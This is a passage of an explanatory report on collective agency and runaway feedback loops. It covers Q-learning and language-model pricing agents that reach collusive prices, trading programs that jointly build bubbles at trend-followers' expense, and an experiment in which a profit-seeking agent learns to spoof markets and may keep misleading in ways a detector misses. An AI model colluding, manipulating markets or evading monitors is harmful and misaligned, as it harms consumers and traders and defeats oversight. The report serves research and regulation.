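The language models handled defaults correctly, since they calculated the average, but they had difficulty predicting one another. Although all thirty had the same prompt, some stayed because they expected the others to settle on the better outcome. Others redeemed because they expected a run, assumed even odds or prepared for the worst. Fewer redeemed when the prompt described only the payoffs and didn't mention a fund. Agreement improved when each model received its own slightly inaccurate reading of *θ*. At *θ* = 0.55, all thirty then assumed that the others would redeem below some cutoff. Their reasoning was much the same, but fourteen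 stayed and sixteen redeemed because their readings differed.

Neither group was pursuing a run. A group pursuing a run would compensate if someone blocked part of it, but in this game, blocking some investors gives the others less reason to redeem. Suppose a regulator bars ten of the thirty from redeeming. At *θ* = 0.6, an investor who stays then faces at most 19 redemptions and gets at least $1.02, so the run is no longer an equilibrium. The study didn't test such a ban, and Q-learning investors that had learned low values for staying might keep redeeming for a while, but that would be a failure to adjust to the ban.

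The Q-learning investors kept running even when the fund was strong, which makes them look more determined to run than they were. Their run depended on the size of the occasional loss. In another experiment, the researchers let investors who stayed recover 75 cents in a default, and lowered the payout in good times to keep the average the same. The point at which the Q-learning investors switched to staying fell by about 20 percentage points, to below the level at which staying is always better.

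### When a group counts as one agent

Each of the thirty investors had something to maximize, but that leaves open whether together they formed a further agent with its own goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a mathematical test for this. The paper distinguishes what happens in a system, such as prices and votes, from the mechanisms that produce it, such as a pricing rule or a voter's strategy. An intervention can replace one mechanism, and others may change in response.

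A mechanism is an agent if it responds rationally to the other mechanisms, whatever they are. The usual standard of rationality is best response, which means picking the strategy with the highest expected utility given all the other mechanisms. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the agent. By this standard alone, everything is an agent, since even a rock's behaviour is a best response if its utility is the same for every outcome. An agent is therefore called non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

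To decide whether to treat a group as one agent, we can compare a detailed model of its members with a simpler model that replaces them with one agent. We can intervene in the detailed model and translate the result into the simpler model's terms, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the simpler model. If both methods give the same result for every intervention that the translation covers, the simpler model is a valid abstraction, and it makes sense to treat the group as one agent.

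The first example is the actor-critic method, a common way to train AI systems by trial and error. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic optimizes only the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor optimizes only the predicted reward, so neither is maximizing the reward itself.

Suppose one state of the world brings a reward 90% of the time and another 20% of the time. Action A leads to the first state with probability 0.3, and action B with probability 0.8. An accurate critic predicts a reward with probability 0.41 for A and 0.76 for B, so the actor chooses B. Swapping the effects of the two actions also swaps the critic's predictions, and the actor then chooses A. A single agent that maximized the reward would also choose B before the swap and A after it, so the actor and critic together have a goal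 that neither has alone. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair's choices match such an agent's whatever the probabilities, at least for one-step decisions and a perfectly accurate critic.

Two agents that share a goal do not necessarily count as one agent. In another of their examples, two agents each receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone, but a single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both. The fund has the same structure, since a single agent that chose for all thirty investors and wanted the most money for them would never start a run at *θ* = 0.6. The two agents do count as one if each assumes, when choosing, that the other will respond to its choice. Whether a group counts as one agent therefore depends on how its members reason as well as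 on what they want.

The paper also measures how well the single-agent description fits when it is only approximate. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens in five countries vote on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and predicted each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that predicted no change in pollution.

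| Voting method | Error, country as one agent | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (payments make honesty pay, and the level with the highest total utility wins) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator (one citizen, drawn by lot, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The median vote's 88.6% is the most informative of these results, because nothing guarantees that the simpler model will fit it. Under the first method, the citizens' utilities add up to a country's utility of the form that model assumes, so the description fits by construction, and the missing 5% is the error of the neural network that learned the translation. The random dictator's result is poor partly because no single prediction can anticipate who will be drawn. Each dictator is a perfectly good agent, but the country has no stable preferences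 from one draw to the next.

### Two fixed pricing rules

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out a collective goal. Their Proposition 16 states that a group is not a non-trivial agent in the simpler model if three conditions hold:

1. Every setting of the simpler model's mechanisms corresponds to some intervention in the detailed one.
2. The translation keeps different inputs to the group distinct.
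3. The members' own mechanisms never change in response to other mechanisms.

The proof compares any two settings of everything outside the group. By the first condition, someone could produce both in the detailed model. The members follow the same rules in both, so the group turns inputs into outputs in the same way. The translation doesn't merge any inputs, so the same holds in the simpler model. The group therefore isn't a non-trivial agent, because a non-trivial agent's behaviour must differ between at least two settings.

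The second condition prevents a system from seeming to respond when it doesn't. Suppose a shop's program charges $10 before noon and $20 after, and the simpler model leaves out the time of day. If customers start coming later, the average price rises, and the shop seems to be reacting to them although its pricing rule hasn't changed.

The paper doesn't discuss pricing programs, so the application to the two Amazon sellers is this report's own. The framework doesn't allow prices to cause each other in a circle, so each day's prices have to be separate variables. Ten rounds give twenty prices, each a fixed multiple of the one before. All twenty can be treated as the behaviour of one supposed agent, with the starting price as its input. The simpler model then meets the first two conditions if it records the starting price exactly, not just as "high" or "low", and includes only settings that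 someone could bring about in the real market.

The third condition is a claim about the sellers, and ten days of undisturbed growth can't establish it. The end of the spiral provides a little evidence, since bordeebook's program kept its old multiplier after profnath's rule changed.

If both rules were fixed, the proposition applies, and the two programs were not together a non-trivial agent, whether the supposed goal is high prices, profit or anything else. Somebody did respond to the prices, though the sources differ on who. UPI (2011) reports Eisen's guess that an Amazon worker corrected them, while The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath. If the model includes the sellers, the third condition fails and the proposition no longer rules anything out, but it doesn't follow that the sellers were acting as one. The proposition also doesn't cover programs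 that learn from their profits, including those that learn to keep prices high together.

It also sets a stricter standard for goals than the one used for the torpedo. A torpedo follows its target, but its steering rule never changes and the target's position is only an input to that rule, so by this standard the torpedo isn't a non-trivial agent. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar consequence for most AI systems whose training has ended, counting the training process as the agent rather than the finished system. The sellers' rules are fixed too, so it is also necessary to check whether those rules offset a disturbance in the prices the sellers read. They don't, because if someone halves a price in any round, every later price is half of what it would have been, and the spiral runs about three days late.

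## Changing the conditions to test pricing and trading algorithms

The two Amazon sellers followed fixed rules. Programs that learn from their profits are harder to judge because they can arrive at the same high prices for different reasons. They may have learned to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Or they may have stopped trying low prices too soon to learn that undercutting would be profitable. Retaliation protects the high price in the first case, but in the second the price lasts only until a seller tries a lower one.

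Economists often reserve the word "collusion" for the first case, though several of the papers below use it for both. An experimenter can't distinguish the two cases by prices and profits alone, and so has to interfere with the market and watch how the programs respond.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell estimates the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation, with later profits counting for less. After every action, the program updates one cell:

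new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate *α* is the weight given to the latest experience, and the discount factor *δ* is how much next period's profit counts compared with this period's. Suppose a cell holds 5, *α* is 0.15 and *δ* is 0.95. The program takes the cell's action, earns a profit of 0.3, and lands in a situation whose best cell holds 5.2. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04.

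The last term of the formula makes the estimate for an action depend on the situation that follows it. If the rival charges little after a price cut, every estimate in the new situation is low, so the estimate for the cut falls too. A program can therefore learn to avoid price cuts that its rival would match, without having a model of the rival. But it updates only the cell for the action it took, so a wrong estimate stays wrong until the program tries that action again. To correct such errors, the program sometimes acts at random, usually less often as training goes on.

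### Forcing a price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) puts two such programs in a simulated market. Each firm has a unit cost of 1 and picks one of 15 prices every period. Each program bases its choice only on the last pair of prices. There are 225 possible pairs, so its table has 3,375 cells, one for each price it could pick after each pair.

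If each firm maximizes its profit for a single period, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 on each product. If two separate firms charged that price, either could cut its own to about 1.66 and earn 0.41 for one period, while the other earned 0.20. If both then charged the competitive price of about 1.47 for even one period, the firm that cut its price would lose more than it had gained.

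Most runs took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Depending on the learning settings, profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and 85% of the way in the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. When they removed the programs' memory of past prices, most of this gain disappeared. When they lowered *δ* from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future punishment hardly mattered, the gain fell to 16%. Rounding in the list of allowed prices could account for most of that remainder.

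They then forced one program to cut its price for one period, after which both programs went back to their learned rules. The rival typically responded by lowering its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it, on average by 3 to 4%.

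After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before the prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues argued that a punishment would produce this further drop, but a system simply returning to its resting point wouldn't. This argument is weaker for a pair of lookup tables than for a marble in a bowl, because the tables can send prices almost anywhere on the way back.

### The case against punishment

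One objection is that the programs explored too little. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin traced seemingly collusive prices to this cause in 2023. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that optimized only for current profit. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), these programs set near-monopoly prices when they learned only from prices they had charged, and competitive prices when they also calculated what other prices would have earned.

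Critics, including den Boer and co-authors, also object that the algorithms learn too slowly to matter. A typical run of 850,000 periods would take more than 2,300 years if the algorithms set one price a day, though only about 19 months if they set one a minute. Calvano and colleagues had already noted that prices start to rise much earlier, but they left the time scale as an open issue.

Den Boer and co-authors also questioned the forced price cut as a test. In a market with two prices, they showed that rules that are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme can still produce a cut, a retaliation and a return to the earlier price. A proper test would therefore have to check every possible deviation. Calvano's group defended its reading in a later paper. They call high prices spurious when they result from over-optimistic starting estimates, and genuine when cuts draw retaliation and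 the effect depends on patience.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) carried out the missing check for 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms, switched learning off, and reproduced the original pattern, with a one-period price cut losing money in 92% of pairs. They then calculated the most profitable plan against each partner's fixed table, including plans that deviate repeatedly. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than keeping to the high price.

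The original paper reported an average loss of only 0.2% from imperfect play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two figures are compatible, because they read the earlier check as covering only single price changes, not whole plans. Their training differed somewhat from the original, but when they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

They also forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price anyway, as Epivent and Lambin had found, and prices then returned as usual. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 situations led to the same end state, so prices were certain to return after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, though the random pairs took nearly three times as long.

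None of this rules out the punishment reading by itself. A strict rule may punish any departure, including upward ones, and a forgiving rule should bring prices back from anywhere. The 17.5% figure is stronger evidence against that reading, because a defence that a patient cheater can beat protects the price only against clumsy cheating. These pairs can overcome an obstacle such as a one-period price cut, but not a well-planned series of cuts.

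The programs also fail to keep prices high against a new partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs with learning turned off, prices dropped from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. Calvano's group had run the same test with learning left on. Profits first fell from 85% to about 20% of the way to the monopoly level, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods as the programs kept learning.

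### The same profit from skill and from bad luck

The simulated share trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) is the clearest demonstration that one outcome can have two causes. The market has two informed speculators, who know what an asset is really worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its worth. Another group of investors buys when the price is below the asset's average value and sells when it is above, without trying to learn anything from the price. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price.

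The speculators' own orders move the price against them. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual, and every thousand shares bought raises the price by $1. If each speculator acts alone, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8, and each makes $16,000. If both hold back to 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. But if just one holds back, the other can buy 4,500 and make $20,250, leaving the first with $13,500. Holding back here corresponds to charging a high price in the shop example.

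Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs whose inputs are the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. They ran each setting 1,000 times and ended each run when no program's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

With little noise trading, the speculator programs got about three-quarters of the extra profit that a cartel would make. To find out why, the researchers pushed the price with an unexpected order. The programs ignored a tiny push. After a larger one, they traded aggressively in the next period and then mostly calmed down, and their response was about the same size whether the push was medium or very large. This is a price trigger, a rule of holding back until the price crosses a threshold and then competing hard for a while. The researchers saw the same response when they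 forced one program to overtrade. That program gained for one period, and then both programs traded aggressively and lost. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit fell to zero.

The programs learn this rule indirectly. Early on, when the programs act at random, heavy trading earns more on average, so it gets higher estimates. As random choices become rarer, both programs trade heavily, prices move a lot, and the estimates for that situation settle at a low level. After a modest price move, heavy trading leads back to that low-value situation, so its estimate keeps falling until it drops below the rarely updated estimate for light trading. Both programs then switch to light trading after modest price moves. They still trade heavily after large ones, which serves as the punishment.

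With a lot of noise trading, the speculators also traded lightly, but without any threat of retaliation to keep them from trading more. When the researchers forced one of them to overtrade, it made more money at the other's expense, and the other didn't react. The first then went back to light trading, with no sign that it had learned from the higher profit.

The cause is what Dou and colleagues call over-pruning, which also made the Q-learning investors run on sound funds. Suppose heavy orders earn 10 on average and light ones 9, and a program gives each new result a weight of 10%. One unlucky heavy order that loses 40 lowers the program's estimate for heavy orders from 10 to 5, so it switches to light orders and gets no new results to correct the estimate. A lucky gain of 60 would raise the estimate to 15, but the program would keep placing heavy orders, and ordinary results would bring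 the estimate back to 10. Heavy orders lose the most when noise goes against them, so the programs discard them first.

The paper calls the price trigger "artificial intelligence" and the over-pruning "artificial stupidity". The first label overstates what the programs do, because according to the paper they only recognize patterns and never infer what the other speculator did. Each speculator earned about 54 in both the low-noise and high-noise examples, so profits alone don't reveal which mechanism produced them.

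At intermediate noise levels, both mechanisms are weak. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a short account of the work, says that collusion appears at low and high noise "but not in the middle". The curve in the paper is less clear-cut, because profits are lowest in the middle but on average stay somewhat above the competitive level throughout.

Changing other conditions also distinguished the price trigger from over-pruning. Making the programs less patient reduced their extra profit at low noise but made almost no difference at high noise. A learning rate close to zero, which averages luck over many more trades, removed most of the extra profit at high noise. Having only one speculator learn more accurately also mattered at high noise, because that speculator had a lot to gain at its partner's expense. The price trigger also needs many investors who ignore what prices reveal.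 With few of them, informed traders have to trade so lightly that the price carries little information about anyone's trades, and only over-pruning appeared, at every level of noise.

Yang, a discussant of the paper, asks in the slides *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* whether anyone would train a trading program for so long, or have enough data to do so while market conditions keep changing. The objection is stronger against the price trigger than against over-pruning, because short training on noisy data makes a program over-prune, discarding good actions too early.

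### Language models

Slow training is less of an obstacle for language models, which are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in Calvano's market and told them to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning how rivals might react. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, as did GPT-5.2 in a 2026 revision of the paper. The results were sensitive to small changes in the wording of the instructions. Repeating the point about long-run profit brought profits close to the monopoly level, while adding that lower prices sell more units led to lower prices.

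To test whether reasoning about price wars affected a model's prices, Fish and colleagues rewound some sessions and replaced the model's written reasoning with text from other sessions that advised against price wars. Its prices rose substantially. The models also tended to follow a rival's low price with low prices of their own. This is weaker evidence of punishment, because a firm that cares only about today's profit also lowers its price somewhat when a rival does.

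In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether agents punish a rival for cutting its price. They copied a running market, forced one agent to cut its price in the copy, and gave both versions the same random draws. Any later difference between the two versions therefore came from the price cut, apart from some randomness in the models' answers. A rival that maximizes current profit also lowers its price, by 29 to 44% of the original cut, so a response counts as enforcement only if it is stronger than that and makes the cut unprofitable.

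They trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals and then paired each copy with itself.

| Training rival | Profit, from competitive (0) to monopoly (1) | Response to a 10% cut | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.10 | none | a fixed markup |
| One that copies its last price | 0.96 | none | to keep prices high |
| One that undercuts | 0.96 | matches it in full | to match cuts |

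The second and third agents earn the same, but anyone could undercut the second without consequence, because it learned to avoid punishment but not to inflict it. Even the third kind is a weak defence. Only four of nine training runs produced it, and in re-runs price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Only one of nine untrained models in the pricing game punished undercutting, and most agents that wrote about price wars never engaged in one. Fish's finding that worries about price wars raise prices can still be right, since an agent may avoid a war that its rival would never start.

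Tran and Yu found over-pruning in trading again. Their Q-learners moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, yet the rival never reacted to cheating, and cheating was profitable. A completely short-sighted learner, which future punishment cannot deter, restrained its trading even more. Their market has no investors who ignore what prices reveal, so the result agrees with what Dou's group found for such markets.

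Results in other recent experiments varied with the setting. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that simulated power generators punished a forced deviation in two low-demand scenarios but not in one with medium demand. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that introducing a different kind of agent lowered high prices, but mixing large and small models did not and could raise them further. In the same experiments, a plain instruction to avoid collusion worked better than any mixture, bringing prices down almost to cost. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also finds that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion.

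### Petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu couldn't observe which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) reports that margins rose by roughly 9% at stations with competitors but not at local monopolies. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) adds that in places with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software.

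Monopolists did not gain, as they should have if the software simply found better prices. The higher margins therefore seem to come from how the stations' programs affect one another, but the data don't show how. The programs may punish price cuts, or they may all have stopped trying low prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) suggests that installing an algorithm can also keep prices high without threats, because it commits a firm to a way of pricing. Nobody tested these explanations by forcing a station to cut its price and observing how a nearby competitor responded.

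### Running the test

An investigator with access to the programs can do what the petrol study couldn't.

1. *Force a deviation.* Copy the market, switch learning off, and make one participant cheat in the copy. Compare the rival's response with that of a firm that only maximizes current profit, and check whether cheating paid. Try rises as well as cuts, and plans that last several periods.
2. *Change the payoffs and retrain.* Make future profits count for less, or hide past prices. It also helps to multiply all costs and prices by ten. The self-trained model in the table kept its markup of half a unit when Tran and Yu did this, and its prices fell below the competitive level.
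3. *Replace one participant* with a program that cheats whenever cheating pays. Do this first with the others' learning off, then with it on.

| Change | If a strategy defends the outcome | If a learning fault produces it |
|---|---|---|
| One participant cheats | rivals retaliate and cheating loses | rivals don't respond and cheating pays |
| The future counts for less | extra profit shrinks | little changes |
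| Programs also learn from actions they didn't take | extra profit can survive | extra profit disappears |
| A persistent cheater joins | the others make cheating costly | the cheater profits until the others relearn |

Real cases, such as Calvano's pairs, can fall between the columns. A defended price may also move when payoffs change. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learners kept their profits high by charging less in booms than in slumps. This makes sense as a defence because undercutting is most profitable when there are many customers to win. But an observer who expected a constant price would mistake the lower prices in booms for competition.

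Even when pricing programs defend a price well, maintaining it is usually a goal of the individual programs at most, not of the group. Each program learned to raise its own profit, and it punished a cheater because doing so had the highest estimated value in that situation. A single agent maximizing the pair's joint profit would shift sales to the firm with lower costs. When Calvano and colleagues gave one firm much lower costs, the programs instead settled on prices that gave the less efficient firm a disproportionate share of the gains, and total profit fell further short of the monopoly level. Part of the shortfall arose because the firms couldn't pay each other, but a single owner wouldn't have needed such payments.

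For the group itself to have the goal, its members would have to make up for one another's failures. With three firms, an investigator could fix one firm's price so that it can't retaliate, and force a second to cheat. If the third then punishes hard enough on its own to make the cheating fail, the group is compensating for a lost part, much as the frog did when it wiped off the acid with its other foot.

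## Looking for a participant who gains from the cascade

In the overheated office, the electricity supplier profits from the wasted power whether or not it bribed the technician. Someone gains from almost any cascade, so a gain by itself proves little. Sometimes, though, a participant starts or feeds a runaway loop among others to make money from it. Cutting a link still stops the loop, which has no goal of its own, but the participant does have a goal and may look for another loop to use.

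### Buying ahead of the trend-followers

The economist Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that speculators who push prices away from their proper level must on average buy high and sell low, and so lose money. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that this argument can fail when other traders follow trends, buying after a rise and selling after a fall. Informed speculators can then buy early, and the rise they cause brings in the trend-followers, who push the price higher.

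*Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?* (Arnold and Brunner, 2012) restates the model in a form that allows a small worked example. Suppose everyone expects an asset to pay out $100 a share. Speculators learn on day 1 that the expected payout is $110, and ordinary investors learn this on day 2. Trend-followers buy half a share on day 2 for every dollar the price rose on day 1. Speculators and ordinary investors together want an extra dollar above the expected payout for each share they sell to the trend-followers.

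Without speculators, the price stays the same on day 1, so the trend-followers have no reason to buy. The price then goes to $110 on day 2.

With speculators, the price rises to $120 on day 1 instead of stopping at $110. If it stopped at $110, the $10 rise would make the trend-followers buy 5 shares on day 2 and push the price to $115. Anyone who bought at $110 could then resell at a profit, so the speculators keep buying. A day 1 price of $115 would lead to $117.50 on day 2, and a day 1 price of $117.50 would lead to $118.75. Each step is half the one before, so this is a loop with a gain of 0.5, but it runs through the speculators' expectations and not through actual trades.

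| | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without speculators | $100 | $100 | $110 | $110 |
| With speculators | $100 | $120 | $120 | $110 |

The trend-followers end up with 10 shares that cost them $120 each and will pay about $110, so they lose $100 on average. Only the speculators caused the rise, but if they are half of the other investors, they get $50 of this. The other $50 goes to the ordinary investors, who knew nothing on day 1 and sold because $120 looked too high.

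That profit is also partly a payment for risk. The payout is uncertain, and anyone who has sold shares they don't own loses money if it exceeds $120. Arnold and Brunner therefore treat whether $120 is a bubble as a semantic question.

The paper also shows that the same speculators can steady the price. Suppose there is one more trading day before the payout, and trend-followers respond only to the previous day's rise. Without speculators, the price goes 100, 100, 110, 115, because the trend-followers chase the rise on day 2. With speculators, it goes 100, 110, 110, 110. The trend-followers still buy on day 2, but they sell again on day 3, so the speculators can take the other side of these trades without risk and don't need a higher price. The speculators' motive is the same in both versions, and only the timing of the trend-followers' purchases differs.

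None of this requires a clever human trader. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives De Long's result for AI agents that learn while trading with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula.

### Programs that build a bubble together

In a follow-up to their study of collusion, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their Q-learning speculators the ability to plan. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026) describes a market with trend-followers, arbitrageurs who can only partly correct wrong prices, and a few informed speculators whose trades are large enough to move the price.

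Goldstein calls the earlier method "reactive" Q-learning because the program only reacts to previous outcomes. A planning program also accounts for how its current trades will change the conditions it trades in later. This helps it build a bubble, because paying more for an asset than it is worth makes sense only as a step towards selling it for even more.

After good news, the planning programs buy together and push the price above the asset's true value. They then sell together, and the price falls back to that value. They profit from both the rise and the fall, at the expense of the trend-followers. The programs can also do the reverse and push a price too low.

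To do this, the programs have to overcome two obstacles. One is that each speculator wants to sell before the others when a bubble is large. Suppose two speculators each hold 1,000 shares at a price of $120, and the price drops steadily by $5 for every 1,000 shares sold. If they sell together, each gets an average of $115 a share. If one sells first, it gets an average of $117.50 and the other gets $112.50. Economists call this time inconsistency, because a plan that suited everyone at the start no longer suits them when it is time to carry it out.

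The other obstacle is that the speculators can do little to punish one that breaks the plan unless a large bubble forms, and a large bubble makes cheating tempting. According to Dou, the programs overcame both obstacles without communicating, by using "compounded" price triggers, a more elaborate version of the threshold rule from the earlier study. When trend-following was strong, they settled on creating and exploiting bubbles.

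In the earlier market, which had no trend-followers, speculators made their extra profit by holding back. The comparison is imperfect because those programs couldn't plan, but it suggests that without trend-followers the bubbles would end and speculators would still seek profit at other traders' expense.

Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, since an algorithm can't detect whether it is in a laboratory. That is a fair point about the speculators, but not about the trend-followers who lose to them. Real trend-followers who keep losing money may change their strategy or leave, and then the speculators have no loop to exploit.

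### A program that learned to mislead

Spoofing means placing orders intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. It is illegal in the United States. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether a trading program whose only goal was profit would learn to spoof.

Byrd's simulated market had 1,000 ordinary traders, who acted on their own estimates of a share's value, and ten fast traders, who predicted price moves from the orders waiting in the market. He added a Q-learning agent whose reward was its trading profit minus a small cost for each request to the exchange. One version couldn't cancel orders and made about $400 a day. Another could place orders slightly below the current price and cancel them. It learned to spoof and made between $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its orders.

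Byrd trained a neural network to recognize spoofing in sequences of twenty actions, some of them from a spoofing program he had written by hand. It misclassified 37 of about 520,000 test sequences. He then used the network's score, which runs from 0 to 1, to train the agent in two ways. Reward shaping reduces the agent's reward for a profitable sale in proportion to the score, so a profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.8 counts as $200. Action reranking makes the agent less likely to choose an action that would make its recent behaviour look like spoofing, without changing the reward.

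| Agent | Spoofing score | Agent's daily profit | Daily loss per fast trader* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| With reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| With action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

*Average for nine of the ten. The one closest to the exchange did better.

Nobody told the agent to spoof, but Byrd had given it a short list of possible actions and had checked beforehand that a fixed spoofing strategy built from them was profitable. The experiment shows that a program will learn to manipulate a market if its available actions allow it and manipulation is the most profitable option. It is weaker evidence of how often a program would learn to do so in a real market, where there are far more possible actions.

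Both training methods worked by the detector's standard. But the fast traders still lost about 47 times as much in the reranked agent's market as they did when the agent couldn't cancel orders. The agent may have found honest ways to profit from them, or it may have kept misleading them in ways the detector missed. Byrd warns that his method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognizes.

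His figures also show that asking who gained can be misleading. With the unrestricted agent in the market, the ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day. The agent got less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 ordinary traders, who had done nothing to cause the losses. The agent stands out only in gains per trader, having made about nine times as much as the average ordinary trader.

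### Navinder Sarao and the crash of 2010

In February 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport, with fraud and spoofing related to the 6 May 2010 crash. He fought extradition for a year, and in November 2016 pleaded guilty to one count each of spoofing and wire fraud. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016), he admitted placing large orders on one side of the E-mini market to give a false impression of interest. NDTV reports that he also admitted using an automated program to manipulate the market and making at least $12.8 million from the scheme. The authorities had accused him of making $40 million over five years, according to Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing*.

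The plea establishes what he intended his orders to do, but it is much weaker evidence of what they did on 6 May, since a trader can commit both offences without causing a crash. The CFTC's complaint, quoted in Nautilus, alleged that his activity caused a sudden loss of liquidity and "directly contributed" to the fall in prices. In CAIA's account of the prosecution's theory, his spoofing was small compared with the market but came at just the wrong moment, while the mutual fund was selling its 75,000 contracts.

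Aldrich and colleagues disagreed. Fortune (2016) quotes their conclusion that it is "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, or that the crash was a foreseeable result of them. In their view, the nervous market and the fund's large order are enough to explain it. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* quotes them confirming that sell orders built up in the hour before the crash, but only far from the current price.

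The two sides are partly answering different questions, because someone can contribute to a crash that he couldn't have caused alone. They also disagree about how the spoofer's orders affected the market, which matters because a small increase in gain can deepen a crash more than a small amount of extra selling. Suppose the fund's selling would lower the price by 10 points if nobody reacted, and the market's gain is 0.9. The total fall is then 10 / (1 − 0.9), or 100 points. If the spoofer adds a push of 1 point, the fall becomes 110 points. But if his orders scare off buyers and raise the gain to 0.92, the fund's selling produces a fall of 125 points even without that push.

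The CFTC blamed Sarao for a loss of liquidity, in effect claiming that he raised the feedback loop's gain. The finding that the sell orders built up far from the current price counts against this, since traders have less reason to react to such orders. It isn't decisive, because some trading algorithms may have taken those orders into account.

Sarao's five years of similar conduct make an innocent explanation implausible, but only one crash on this scale occurred in that time, so his orders weren't sufficient to cause one. The same reasoning applies to the fund, whose broker's program had reportedly handled much larger trades without trouble. The crash probably required several conditions at once, in which case no single percentage describes how much any one participant contributed.

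The question mattered for Sarao's sentencing. World Finance's *Did the Hound of Hounslow cause the 2010 flash crash?* explains that US sentencing guidelines take into account the financial harm that an offender could reasonably have foreseen. His scheme didn't need a crash, though, and that matters more for judging the loop. He was pursuing profit by misleading other traders, so even if his orders helped cause the crash, he wasn't necessarily aiming for one.

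### Evidence that separates an instigator from a beneficiary

The positions that participants took before the cascade are more informative than their profits. In the three-day example, speculators and ordinary investors made the same profit, but on day 1 the speculators bought from the ordinary investors. Brunnermeier and Nagel studied the technology bubble of the late 1990s this way, using the shareholdings that large hedge funds have to report every quarter. They found that the funds had invested heavily in technology shares and had reduced many of those holdings before prices fell. This fits De Long's account of speculators who ride a trend, but it doesn't show that the funds drew anyone else in. The quarterly reports also leave out bets on falling prices and anything that a fund bought and sold within the quarter.

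Repeated success makes luck a less likely explanation, but when many people trade, some will succeed repeatedly by chance. A trader who guesses has an even chance of being on the right side of a sudden price move, and about one chance in a thousand of being right ten times in a row. More than 15,000 accounts traded E-minis around the time of the 2010 crash, so if all of them had guessed, about 15 would have had such a record. A longer record may only mean that the trader forecasts well. The evidence is stronger if, each time, the trader also did something that helped to start the move and made little sense otherwise. For example, someone who merely expects a price to fall has no need to place sell orders that he intends to cancel. Cancellations alone aren't enough, since honest traders also withdraw orders when prices change.

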